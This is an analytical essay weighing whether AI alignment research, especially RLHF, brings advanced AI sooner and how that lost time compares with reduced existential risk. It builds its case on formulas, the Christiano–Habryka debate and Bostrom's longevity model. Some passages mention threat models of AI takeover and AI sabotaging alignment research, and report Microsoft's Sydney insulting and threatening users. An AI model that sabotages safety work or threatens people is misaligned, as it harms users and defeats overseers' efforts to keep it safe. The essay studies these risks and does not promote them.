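Some forum writers measure risk reduction in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. This is the fixed-points form, in which the reference research averts 2,000 microdooms at any p. Stephen McAleese also works in points in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thinks the figure might have been 90 percent or more without any alignment work, while a well-known estimate of 10 percent for the whole century assumed a lot of future work. He then supposes that the risk falls by one percentage point a year for 50 years.

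The assumption that risk falls in a straight line is also a guess. McAleese expects researchers to make the easiest discoveries first, which would slow progress, but he also expects the field to grow and its experiments to become more relevant as dangerous systems get closer, which would speed it up. He calls the result very uncertain and is content if it is right to within a factor of ten. His assumptions also leave open how to adjust the estimate for a pessimist. Someone who starts at 99 percent could assume that each year of research still removes one point, so the work takes 99 years, or that the work still takes 50 years, so each year removes about two points.

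In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was deciding whether to go into AI safety posted a calculator for the value of such a career. It assumes that research removes a fixed share of the risk, 5 percent for each doubling of all the safety research ever done. With a risk of only 0.75 percent, the calculator estimates that a new researcher's work is worth about $5 million a year in donations to the charities that GiveWell recommends. If each doubling removes 3 percent instead, the figure drops to $1 million.

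The 5 percent is the low end of a range that a forum commenter suggested for an earlier estimate, and the student says nobody has measured it. The commenter wanted to correct for diminishing returns, because a field of 500 people should have much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. The commenter also noted that research has more risk to remove if doom is likely without any research. That is a reason to expect more points per doubling for a pessimist, as is the case when research removes a fixed share of the risk.

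Under the calculator's assumption, removing 2 percent of the risk, as the reference research does at a p of 10 percent, would take new safety research equal to about 31 percent of all the field has produced. Removing the 0.62 percent needed to break even would take about 9 percent. Few single papers could contribute that much, though a single paper is also unlikely to bring AI three months closer. The calculator doesn't account for research speeding up AI. One reader called the possibility of harm its biggest omission and said much past safety research had sped up AI by making it easier to sell.

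In a half-joking essay for April Fools' Day in 2022, Yudkowsky proposed that people measure what they achieve by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On this scale each doubling of the odds counts as one bit, whether it takes the chance of survival from 50 to 67 percent or from one in a million to two in a million. He wanted a goal that people could still make progress towards when survival looked very unlikely. He also wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the chance was around 50 percent, where a given proportional change in the odds changes the probability most.

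This makes log odds a way to value progress, but Yudkowsky did not say that a given project would add the same number of bits at any p, and there is little reason to expect it to. Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that even if two groups have the same mix of the factors that determine who responds to a treatment, its effect on the odds will match only if the treatment does nothing or the groups started with the same risks.

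Valuing bits can also lead to different decisions from valuing years of life, because a bit counts the same whatever p is. At a p of 99 percent, one bit raises the chance of survival by almost one percentage point, a net gain of 54 days per person after subtracting the three months. At 99.99 percent, one bit adds only 0.01 percentage points, and the same research loses about 90 days per person.

Gan uses hazard, in a model of an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month at the rate:

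dS/dt = σ(F) × y(s)

Here F is how capable the company's best model is, and s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. The yield, σ, is how much a month of research adds to the stock of safety knowledge, S, when the company devotes its usual share to it, and y is a multiplier that rises if the share is larger. The hazard in any month is what it would have been without safety knowledge, multiplied by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every later model.

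Extra spending has limited effect in this model. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, since a company can learn a lot by studying models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power spent on safety. A company that raised this share from its usual 5 percent to 100 percent would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

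The model also assumes that research reduces every source of hazard by the same proportion. This fits research that makes AI systems safer in general, but it overstates the benefit of research that solves only one of many problems. The main version assumes that everything learned on early AI models fully protects later ones, although Gan also tries a version in which half of that knowledge goes out of date.

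Gan uses a yield of 0.086, which means that a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. This number is inferred from two judgments in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project for slowing AI development. The AI Futures Project supposes, "for the sake of example", that full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that a government limit on each company's risk could reduce this to about 40 percent.

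Gan treats the limit as a 12-month pause before the most dangerous period, with safety research continuing at its usual rate, and asks what yield would produce that improvement. The total hazard has to fall from 1.39 to 0.51. A yield of 0.086 would achieve this, because twelve months of research would multiply the hazard by 0.36, reducing it to 0.49, and the models already in use during the pause would add 0.02.

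At a p of 99 percent, one month of such research removes just under half a percentage point of risk. At 75 percent it removes about 3 points, while McAleese expected a whole year to remove one point, but the two estimates cover different periods. Gan's period begins when AI can already do all of a company's software engineering, and Gan cites an argument by Amodei that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

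Gan writes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in units of hazard, and the fitted yield depends heavily on the two example figures. If the limit on risk had lowered the chance of takeover to 60 percent instead of 40, the same calculation would have given a yield of about 3.6 percent a month, less than half as much.

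## How much time alignment research removes

In the reference case, the research brings advanced AI three months closer. Checking whether a real project has a similar effect would require comparing when advanced AI arrives with the project and without it, and nobody can observe both.

The time removed, τ, is the arrival date of advanced AI without the research minus the arrival date with it, after everyone else has adjusted. Those adjustments can affect τ more than the research itself does. If a team publishes a training method that a rival would have found a year later, the rival no longer has to look for it. Investors who like the resulting product may put more money into AI, which increases τ, while a government alarmed by the product may slow the industry, which reduces τ or even makes it negative.

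Suppose a result makes AI progress faster by a fraction s, and somebody else would have supplied the same result D years later. Then, roughly:

τ ≈ s × D

A method that speeds up progress by 2 percent, and comes a year before anyone else would have found it, removes about a week.

If a discovery puts the field a month ahead and exponential growth then continues as before, the field reaches every later milestone one month early. The head start stays at a month even though the gap in capabilities widens. The head start grows only if the discovery also raises the later growth rate, for example by attracting investment that would never have come otherwise.

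### How a safer model can bring AI closer

Results from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suggest that aligning a model can also make it more capable. People who worry about AI have often assumed that making a system safe would make it less capable or more expensive, and they call this loss an alignment tax. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Anthropic reported in 2022 that this kind of training made large models more capable as well as better behaved, but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) less capable.

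*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues for such methods because even companies that care little about safety will adopt them to stay competitive. But a method that every company wants for its capability gains can also remove time before advanced AI arrives. One commenter on the essay noted that the people rating answers probably reward helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and suspected that a company could tell them to ignore harmlessness without losing any capability.

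The next example may be scalable oversight, finding ways to check AI work that is too difficult for people to judge unaided. Ngo (2026), a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, suspects in *What just happened?* that this could be the next big bottleneck for capabilities. Developers can easily train a model on mathematics problems with known answers, but they have no such answers for a research plan or a legal strategy. A reliable way of grading those would help developers notice when a model was misleading them, and they could also use the grades to train the next model.

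Alignment research can also make a model easier to sell without making it smarter. This is the main mechanism in Nielsen's argument that alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities. Early chatbots often produced offensive answers, and RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for customers, governments and the press. Its success attracted money and talent to the race for superintelligence. Nielsen expects each generation of alignment methods to likewise keep more powerful systems acceptable to the public and therefore profitable. He says many people doing alignment work at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, but he desperately hopes he is wrong.

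Nielsen calls most alignment work "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for it whether or not anyone worries about extinction. He concludes that a person who wants to help should nearly always do something else. But if a company would have filled the job anyway, the person who takes it barely brings advanced AI closer, just as they barely reduce the risk. His argument that alignment work does harm therefore applies better to the field as a whole, or to a method developed years before companies would have paid for it, than to one more researcher at a large company.

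Safety research can also remove time by making a company willing to release a system sooner. Suppose a company will release a system once it believes the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent or lower, and the chance is now 7 percent. Without extra research, it would take two years to get the risk down to 5 percent. With extra research, the risk falls to 5 percent now, and the company releases the system two years earlier, so τ is two years. People face a 5 percent risk either way, so δ is zero.

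The 5 percent threshold is also probably too high for everyone else, since the company keeps the profits but bears only a small part of the loss if things go wrong. But a company under enough pressure from competitors might have released the system even at 7 percent. In that case the research does not bring the release forward, and δ is the full two points. The release date affects when advanced AI arrives because revenue from one system pays for the next.

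The value of alignment research depends largely on whether the small failures of early systems resemble the large failures of later ones. A household robot that occasionally injures children won't sell, so its maker has to fix that problem first. The fix is valuable safety research if it also works on far more capable systems. But if those systems fail in new ways, it mainly helps the company earn the money to build them.

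### The dispute over human feedback

RLHF is the best documented case of alignment research that may have shortened the time to advanced AI. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a first step towards methods in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. OpenAI finished its first project applying RLHF to language models in 2019 and released ChatGPT in late 2022. Within two months, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

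In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argues that this research did far more good than harm. He thinks it is hard to work on difficult alignment problems before someone has implemented the basic solutions. He also thinks that RLHF was not very important to companies' revenue at the time, and that training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well as RLHF. In a footnote he added later, he makes what he calls a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

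Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe. In a comment on Christiano's essay just after ChatGPT's success, he argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF.

Christiano called the figure unreasonable at first, and asked Habryka how much was invested in AI in total. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, including internal spending by companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought this total varied by about 50 percent from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. By that estimate, product success accounted for $50–125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion seemed a plausible share for the most successful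 AI product yet. Another commenter thought the total was much too high, and put the big technology companies' investment at closer to $50 billion.

Christiano objected that if every important event had an effect that large, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later withdrew part of this objection. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for 100 independent causes that each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

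Once he understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, Christiano was probably happy to accept an increase of $10 billion, or 2 to 5 percent. He guessed that this would bring advanced AI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If AI investment doubles every year, a lasting increase of 2 to 5 percent puts it one and a half to four weeks ahead of schedule. The effect on when advanced AI arrives should be smaller, because progress also depends on things money cannot quickly buy, such as experienced researchers.

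Christiano's overall guess was that the release of ChatGPT brought AGI one to four weeks closer, and Habryka's was 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and so would speed it up three to five times as much. That multiplier alone turns an estimate of one to two weeks into three to ten. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

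For each of these guesses, the basic model's break-even formula, δ = τp/(L + τ) with L = 40 and q = 1, gives the risk reduction that would make up for the lost time. Here "a few days" means four.

| What removed the time | Whose guess | Time removed | Break-even δ, p = 10% | Break-even δ, p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | a few days | 0.003 points | 0.03 points |
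| $10 billion of extra investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks | 0.005–0.01 points | 0.05–0.09 points |
| Release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks | 0.005–0.02 points | 0.05–0.19 points |
| Release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks | 0.04–0.08 points | 0.38–0.75 points |

The three months in the reference case fall within Habryka's range. If research removed four weeks, the same reduction of 0.2 points would be worth it at any p. The research would break even at a p of about 52 percent if it removed eight weeks, and at about 26 percent if it removed 16. So the disagreement between Christiano and Habryka matters a lot to someone with a high doom estimate, but hardly at all to someone whose estimate is 10 percent.

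The last two rows overstate the time lost to RLHF unless it caused all of ChatGPT's impact. Habryka attributed at least half of that impact to RLHF. Half of his range is four to eight weeks, which gives a break-even of 0.19 to 0.38 points at a p of 99 percent. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He thought people were amazed because they had not noticed how good language models had become, and ChatGPT gave many of them their first easy way to find out.

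### What later evidence adds

The evidence on how much RLHF contributed is mixed. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released two versions of its language model, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF version was only modestly better, though the two versions may also have differed in their training data. But one user who had tried conversing with the earlier version was unimpressed, and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

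In early 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened users. Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows AI closely, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that imitation alone could not produce a viable product. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Another commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones. That would explain why Christiano saw only modest gains on ordinary tasks, even though a company worried about its reputation might find RLHF essential.

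Ngo sides with Habryka. He cites OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred the answers of a small model with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The evaluator Beth Barnes told him that this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please its raters. Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had expected RLHF to fail and later concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Hassabis was describing DeepMind's own experience with a chatbot trained this way. His change of mind is some evidence that RLHF mattered commercially, but it doesn't show how long the industry would have taken to adopt RLHF without Christiano.

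The estimates in weeks are more than three years old, and the sums of money they start from now look small. According to a figure Ngo cites, AI investment made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He calls the release of ChatGPT one of the events that sped up AI most, but does not say how many weeks it removed, because he doubts that anyone can estimate such things reliably. The investment boom might mean that Habryka's $10 billion was far too low, or that language models were becoming so useful that investors would soon have noticed them without ChatGPT.

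Alignment researchers may also have removed time through work other than RLHF. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a project to let language models browse the internet. Several safety-minded researchers joined it because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, justified building larger language models partly by saying that safety research needed them. Christiano opposed this at the time, according to Ngo. Christiano has also written that the big argument against his colleagues' impact concerns their part in training language models, not RLHF. An estimate of τ for a particular alignment method should exclude this other work, but someone deciding whether to fund a whole safety team at an AI company should probably include it.

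### Would somebody else have done it?

If others would soon have done the same research, D is small, and so is τ. Christiano says RLHF was going to happen sooner or later. He notes that John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and liked to make useful things. Habryka replies that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if convinced that it would speed up AI. Habryka also notes that the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI.

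The same problem came up at DeepMind. According to Ngo, Geoffrey Irving led early RLHF work on language models at OpenAI, then moved to DeepMind and started both its first large language model and a chatbot trained with RLHF. Researchers at each company could say that someone elsewhere would do the work if they didn't, but that person was often another alignment researcher reasoning the same way.

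Suppose three teams can each develop a method this year, and nobody else could for another two years. If one team holds back, the other two still go ahead, so each team's τ is zero. If all three hold back, the method comes two years later. If the method speeds up progress by 5 percent, the three teams together remove more than a month, even though each team's own effect is zero. Ngo advises people to choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group, partly because others will copy the decision or reach it by the same reasoning.

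Conversely, if a company needs both of its founders, each could have prevented everything it did, so adding up their separate effects counts the company's work twice. So τ is the difference a particular decision makes, and the τs of separate decisions need not add up to the speed-up they cause together.

Chain-of-thought prompting offers some evidence on how long a good idea takes to reappear. The technique, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, became an important way to improve language models. According to Ngo, the pseudonymous researcher Janus knew about it more than a year before it became widely known, and did not publicise it for fear of speeding up AI. One case proves little, but it suggests that D can be a year or more for a simple idea that anyone with access to a model could have tried.

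Replacement reduces the benefits of research as well as its harms. If another team would have developed RLHF two years later, the early work advanced both the sale of chatbots and the study of better alignment methods by two years. One commenter on Ngo's essay compared counting replacement on only one side to accounting fraud. Christiano counts it on both sides. He says doing RLHF early was useful mainly because it let people start on the next methods sooner. But he had expected those methods to begin working on models roughly 100 times smaller than the ones they eventually needed. He calls this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact, because he could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

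Some kinds of research are more likely than others to be done anyway. A company has a strong reason to learn how to stop its chatbot from insulting customers. It has much less reason to pay for abstract theory about future systems, because any competitor could use the results. Theory is therefore more likely to add to the world's safety research. But if it supplied a missing step towards more capable AI, it would also remove more time, since nobody else was about to find that step.

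### How much a small field can contribute

Christiano also argues that safety research should account for only a small part of AI progress, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed AI up, and because adding people to a crowded field brings diminishing returns.

AI safety researchers are still few in 2026. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* counts publications instead, using a language model to classify them by title, but warns that one company's list of academic papers is not comparable with another's website posts.

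Computing power may be a better measure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power. In their hypothetical example, 64 percent goes to capabilities research, 19 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to filters that block misuse and 4 percent to research that does not improve capabilities. If that last 4 percent did advance capabilities as much per chip as the 64 percent does, it would add about a sixteenth to the capabilities effort. A year of it would then bring advanced AI about three weeks closer, or less with diminishing returns.

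But this is a poor way to estimate how much time alignment research removes, because Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. RLHF would therefore fall within the 64 percent. The 4 percent contains only research that hardly affects capabilities, and so hardly affects when advanced AI arrives.

Larsen and Dean's estimate of the effect of a slowdown is more useful for judging the reference case. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The three months in the reference case is a quarter of that. It would be remarkable for a single alignment project to undo a quarter of the delay from such a drastic policy, although Habryka, for one, thinks ChatGPT removed as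 much time.

RLHF also shows why the share of AI staff working in a field can be a bad guide to how much the field affects when advanced AI arrives. If most alignment projects have no effect on the arrival date and a few bring it much closer, the average effect may be small even though those few projects account for nearly all the time removed. A researcher choosing a project needs to know whether it is likely to be one of them.

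AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports a poll of about 125 alignment researchers, recruited mainly through online forums. About 70 percent disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some chance of advancing capabilities, and about 65 percent disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Respondents greatly overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work.

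More than 60 percent of the same researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio suggests that they think capabilities are already advancing so fast that alignment research can add little to their speed, which would mean they expect τ to be small. But someone who expected a large τ could give the same answers if they also expected a large δ. The respondents also do alignment research for a living, which gives them a reason to think well of it.

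### Does early progress slow later progress?

If alignment research speeds up AI now, later progress may be slower, which would recover some of the lost time. Christiano argues that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that people could make quickly once they noticed them. Companies would have underestimated language models for longer and invested less, then rushed to catch up when they saw what the models could do. Christiano expects that this rush would have cancelled most of the delay from avoiding RLHF.

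If a project speeds up AI by ten weeks at first, and 80 percent of that time is later regained because fewer easy improvements are left, τ is two weeks. The argument works best when the arrival date is determined by something the research cannot affect. Suppose dangerous AI needs a certain number of chips, and factories will not have made them before 2032. Better training methods in 2027 would then improve that year's chatbots without making dangerous AI arrive any sooner.

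Ngo thinks people have used the overhang argument far too freely. The ordinary assumption is that starting earlier means finishing earlier. The overhang argument needs some other limit that will hold progress back later, and people tended to assume one without saying what it was. One person would speed up algorithms, counting on a shortage of money to slow progress, while another would raise investment, counting on a shortage of ideas. If enough people use the argument to speed up different parts of AI development, no limit remains.

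Chip supply was the most plausible limit, but companies have since spent enormous sums to increase it. Ngo recalls Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would help reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise huge amounts of money for new chip factories, which would increase such an overhang.

Many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility of a software-only singularity, in which AI systems rapidly accelerate AI progress without additional chips. Ngo doesn't expect one, but anyone who does can't assume that a limited chip supply will later make up for the time that earlier research removed.

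The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replying to Ngo, agreed that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect, but still thought that RLHF had been the right first step and that Ngo had not examined the benefits of alignment research carefully enough. The concession carries some weight because it comes from someone who defends alignment research and does it professionally. The overhang argument may still hold for a particular project, but only if there is a specific limit on later progress and some reason to believe that nobody will remove it.

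### A month of progress when AI does the research

If AI research keeps accelerating, the time an early result removes also depends on what limits progress. Suppose a result published today puts the field where it would otherwise have been in a month. If the pace of research depends on how good AI already is, everything that follows, including the arrival of advanced AI, happens a month earlier. The time removed, τ, is one month even if the last month before arrival contains as much progress as a year does now.

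If the pace instead depends on events with their own schedule, such as the opening of new power stations and chip factories, the head start shrinks. Suppose that by the time advanced AI arrives, the field is moving eight times as fast as today, for reasons unrelated to the result. τ is then about four days, the time the field will need to make what is now a month of progress.

Faster research also means others would rediscover a method sooner. If a method speeds up progress by 5 percent and a rival's AI can rediscover it in a month instead of a year, the method brings advanced AI closer by a day and a half instead of 18 days. For the same reason, keeping results private would delay advanced AI by less.

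But the speed-up may be larger. Ngo says Anthropic has been pushing hard to automate alignment research, and an AI that is good at alignment research will probably be good at capabilities research too. Ngo expects this work to speed up AI's self-improvement much more than its supporters think. The head of the scalable oversight team sees this work as part of a plan in which each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe. The plan works only if each generation is capable enough to be useful and doesn't sabotage the research.

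If a method for training automated alignment researchers also made capabilities research 50 percent faster, a lead of just one month would shorten the time until advanced AI by about two weeks. If p is 99 percent, the method would have to lower the probability of doom by about 0.09 percentage points to make up for those two weeks.

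## What the lost time is worth

At a doom estimate of 99 percent, the reference research loses 61 days per person. That figure assumes survivors live another 40 years on average and people born later don't count. Many people who take superintelligence seriously reject at least one of these assumptions. Some expect superintelligence to cure ageing, and others care mostly about the generations who would never exist if humanity died out.

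### If people alive now could live much longer

The life expectancy of 1,400 years that Bostrom uses for a successful launch assumes that only about 0.07 percent of people die each year. To see what a lost year costs in his model, compare AI that arrives today with AI that arrives in a year. Let V be life expectancy after a safe arrival, here 1,400 years, and let m be the chance that a person dies of ordinary causes in any year before arrival, here 1 in 40. If the AI arrives today, each person can expect this many more years:

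(1 − p)V

If it arrives in a year, they first live one more ordinary year. They then face the same gamble, but only if they are still alive, which has a probability of 1 − m:

1 + (1 − m)(1 − p)V

The difference between the two is what people lose when AI arrives a year early:

**Cost of losing a year = 1 − m(1 − p)V**

With Bostrom's figures, mV is 35, which replaces q in the basic model. When p is 10 percent, the net loss from an early arrival is 1 − 31.5, or −30.5 years, which is a large gain. When p is 99 percent, the net loss is 1 − 0.35, or 0.65 years. It is positive only if (1 − p)V is less than 40, which requires p to be above about 97 percent.

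That is also Bostrom's cut-off for launching at all, because in this version of the model waiting doesn't change the AI's safety or the survivors' remaining life expectancy. So if launching today is better than never launching, it is also better than launching next year.

For research that lowers p by δ and removes a short time τ, the net value per person is:

Net value = δV − τ[1 − m(1 − p)V]

At a p of 99 percent, the safety gain in the reference case is 0.002 × 1,400 = 2.8 years, and the three lost months subtract 0.16 years. The research is worth about 2.6 years of life per person, even to someone almost sure that everyone will die. At a p of 10 percent, it is worth 10.4 years, mostly because advanced AI arrives earlier.

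Lives do not have to be nearly this long to change the verdict. The table applies the same formula to other life expectancies.

| Life expectancy after a safe arrival | Net value, p = 10% | Net value, p = 99% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | +20 days | −61 days | 32% |
| 60 years | +76 days | −46 days | 65% |
| 100 years | +187 days | −16 days | 92% |
| 200 years | +1.3 years | +59 days | none |
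| 1,400 years | +10.4 years | +2.6 years | none |

If p is 99 percent, the research breaks even when V is about 121 years. If V is more than τ/δ, or 125 years, the research is worth doing at any p.

The average can reach 121 years even if most people never get life-extending treatments. One commenter on Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got them. The average would hardly move, and the negative verdict would stand. But if 6 percent of people lived 1,400 years and everyone else lived another 40, the average would be just high enough. A 6 percent chance that safe superintelligence gives everyone 1,400 years would have the same effect. Someone who puts p at 99 percent can therefore conclude that the lost months outweigh the safety gain only if they are quite confident that ageing will remain incurable.

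Other commenters complained that Bostrom gives too little attention to ways of extending life without superintelligence. He models a case in which ordinary deaths fall to 1 in 1,400 a year before launch, but he does not estimate how likely it is. In that case, waiting would be much safer, and at a p of 99 percent the harm from a lost year would rise from 0.65 to 0.99 years. The reference research would still be worth about 2.5 years per person. At that p, its value comes almost entirely from the extra chance of a very long life rather than from saving people who would have died while waiting.

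The value of lost time also varies with age. At a p of 99 percent, superintelligence would give everyone an expected 14 years (1 percent of 1,400). Someone with ten years left would therefore gain from an earlier arrival, while a healthy 20-year-old would lose. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than comfortable people should. Both groups can still agree about the reference research, because its safety gain of 2.8 years is far more than any of them could lose in three months.

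*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* likewise puts the interests of living people first. Its author would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine could have saved might die in that decade. Bostrom's figures support both choices. At a p of 10 percent, a year's delay loses 30.5 years of life per person and each point of risk removed gains 14, so the delay has to remove at least 2.2 points to be worthwhile. People who hold this view would welcome alignment research for bringing AI closer.

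### Whether a very long life is worth that much

A life of 1,400 years may not be worth 35 times as much as a life of 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately, which suggests that later years add less value than earlier ones.

Gambles like this can be used to measure V. Suppose someone would give up 40 certain years for a one-in-three chance of 1,400 years, with immediate death otherwise, but would refuse any worse odds. That person values the long life at three times 40 years, or 120 years, which is almost exactly the value at which the reference research breaks even when p is 99 percent. A more cautious person, who would require better odds, should still judge the research net negative at that p.

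Many people may be far more cautious. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects they would reject even 1 percent. For someone who would accept at most 1 percent, the long life is worth only 40/0.99, or 40.4, ordinary years. The break-even p for the research is then 33 percent, almost the same as in the reference case.

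This is Haggstrom's guess, not a survey result, and it matters why people would refuse. They might not want to live to 1,000. They might also be horrified by the thought of everyone else dying, or of humanity ending. In that case they see doom as worse than losing their own remaining years, so research that makes doom less likely is worth more to them than the calculation suggests.

Bostrom also discusses a view he calls the "full cup", on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view, a 30-year-old has 40 years at stake, as in the reference case. Bostrom thinks the view owes much of its appeal to the illness and loneliness that often come with old age today. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good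 evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence about whether they would want another thousand years.

### If future generations count

All of these calculations count only people who are already alive. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which also counts everyone who might be born later. He adopted the person-affecting perspective for this paper without endorsing it as the whole of ethics. In 2003 he had argued from the impersonal perspective that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than developing technology quickly, because a civilisation that spread through space could support more than 10²³ human lives.

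With a figure that large, the three lost months are negligible. Raising the chance of such a future by 0.2 percentage points adds 2 × 10²⁰ expected lives. Three months for 8.3 billion people is about 2.1 billion years of life, or 28 million lifetimes of 73 years, which is about seven trillion times less. The benefit of reaching a good future earlier is also trivial. If that future lasted a billion years, starting three months sooner would add one part in four billion to its length, while the research raises the chance of having it at all by one in 500. The doom estimate therefore no longer affects the conclusion, and the lost time matters only if losing it makes the AI more dangerous.

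Far fewer than 10²³ people would be enough to reverse the verdict. In the reference case, at a p of 99 percent, the research loses 61 days. To make up for that, humanity's survival has to be worth an extra 84 years for each person now alive, or about 9.5 billion future lives of 73 years. Someone who counts future people equally reaches that total by looking only slightly more than one generation ahead.

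People who give future generations less than equal weight may arrive at a figure lower than 84 years. *Guys I might be an e/acc* favors putting a hundred times as much effort into reducing the chance of 200 million deaths as into an equal reduction in the chance of humanity peacefully dying out. By that standard, humanity peacefully dying out is as bad as two million deaths. If each death takes away 40 years of life, this comes to about four days per person alive.

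It is hard to say which of these attitudes is typical. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that politicians of every kind would consider universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily. Another cited falling birth rates and research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Someone could sincerely care about the future but value it less than the calculation requires. A person who would give up four of their 40 remaining years to guarantee humanity's survival values it at four years, and someone who would give up all 40 has shown only that they value it at 40 or more.

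In Bostrom's own model, though, being willing to give up a modest share of life expectancy can greatly delay when people should want superintelligence. A reader re-ran the model with an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year. In that run, people who care only about their own life expectancy should wait eight months, which gives them an average of 1,120 years of life. If they would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they should wait 11 years.

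A different objection accepts that the far future matters but denies that AI would destroy it. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* distinguishes an asteroid that leaves a dead planet from AI systems that kill everyone and then build a civilisation. It argues that the second, though a disaster for eight billion people, may still leave something to settle the stars. This reduces what is at stake, though perhaps not by enough. Even if the AI civilisation were worth 99 percent as much as a human one, the remaining 1 percent of 10²³ lives would still be 10²¹ lives. The objection makes lost time an important consideration only if the two futures are almost equally good, or if nothing people do now can affect which one lasts.

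The same author doubts that anyone can predict effects over such periods, and notes that experts on housing policy disagree about the next 20 years. That is a strong reason to distrust most claims about the year 3000. Extinction is an unusual case because its permanence is easy to predict. It is much harder to predict whether people who survive the arrival of AI will survive what comes after it.

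### Discounting and later dangers

Discounting can make the verdict negative again, even for people who expect very long lives. Bostrom considers a pure time preference, which means caring less about a year of life only because it comes later. At his middle rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as one today.

This shrinks a life expectancy of 1,400 years to about 33 years in present terms, and one of 40 years to about 18. The highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

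The reference research now loses 66 days per person when p is 99 percent, breaks even when p is about 59 percent, and still gains about 80 days when p is 10 percent. A discount rate as low as 0.8 percent a year makes it a net loss when p is 99 percent.

A higher quality of life can offset this. At a 3 percent discount rate and a p of 99 percent, life after a safe arrival would have to be about 3.6 times as good as life now for the research to break even. Bostrom tests factors of two and ten, one below that threshold and one above it. He also finds that if life improves enough, impatience favors launching sooner, because people want the better life sooner.

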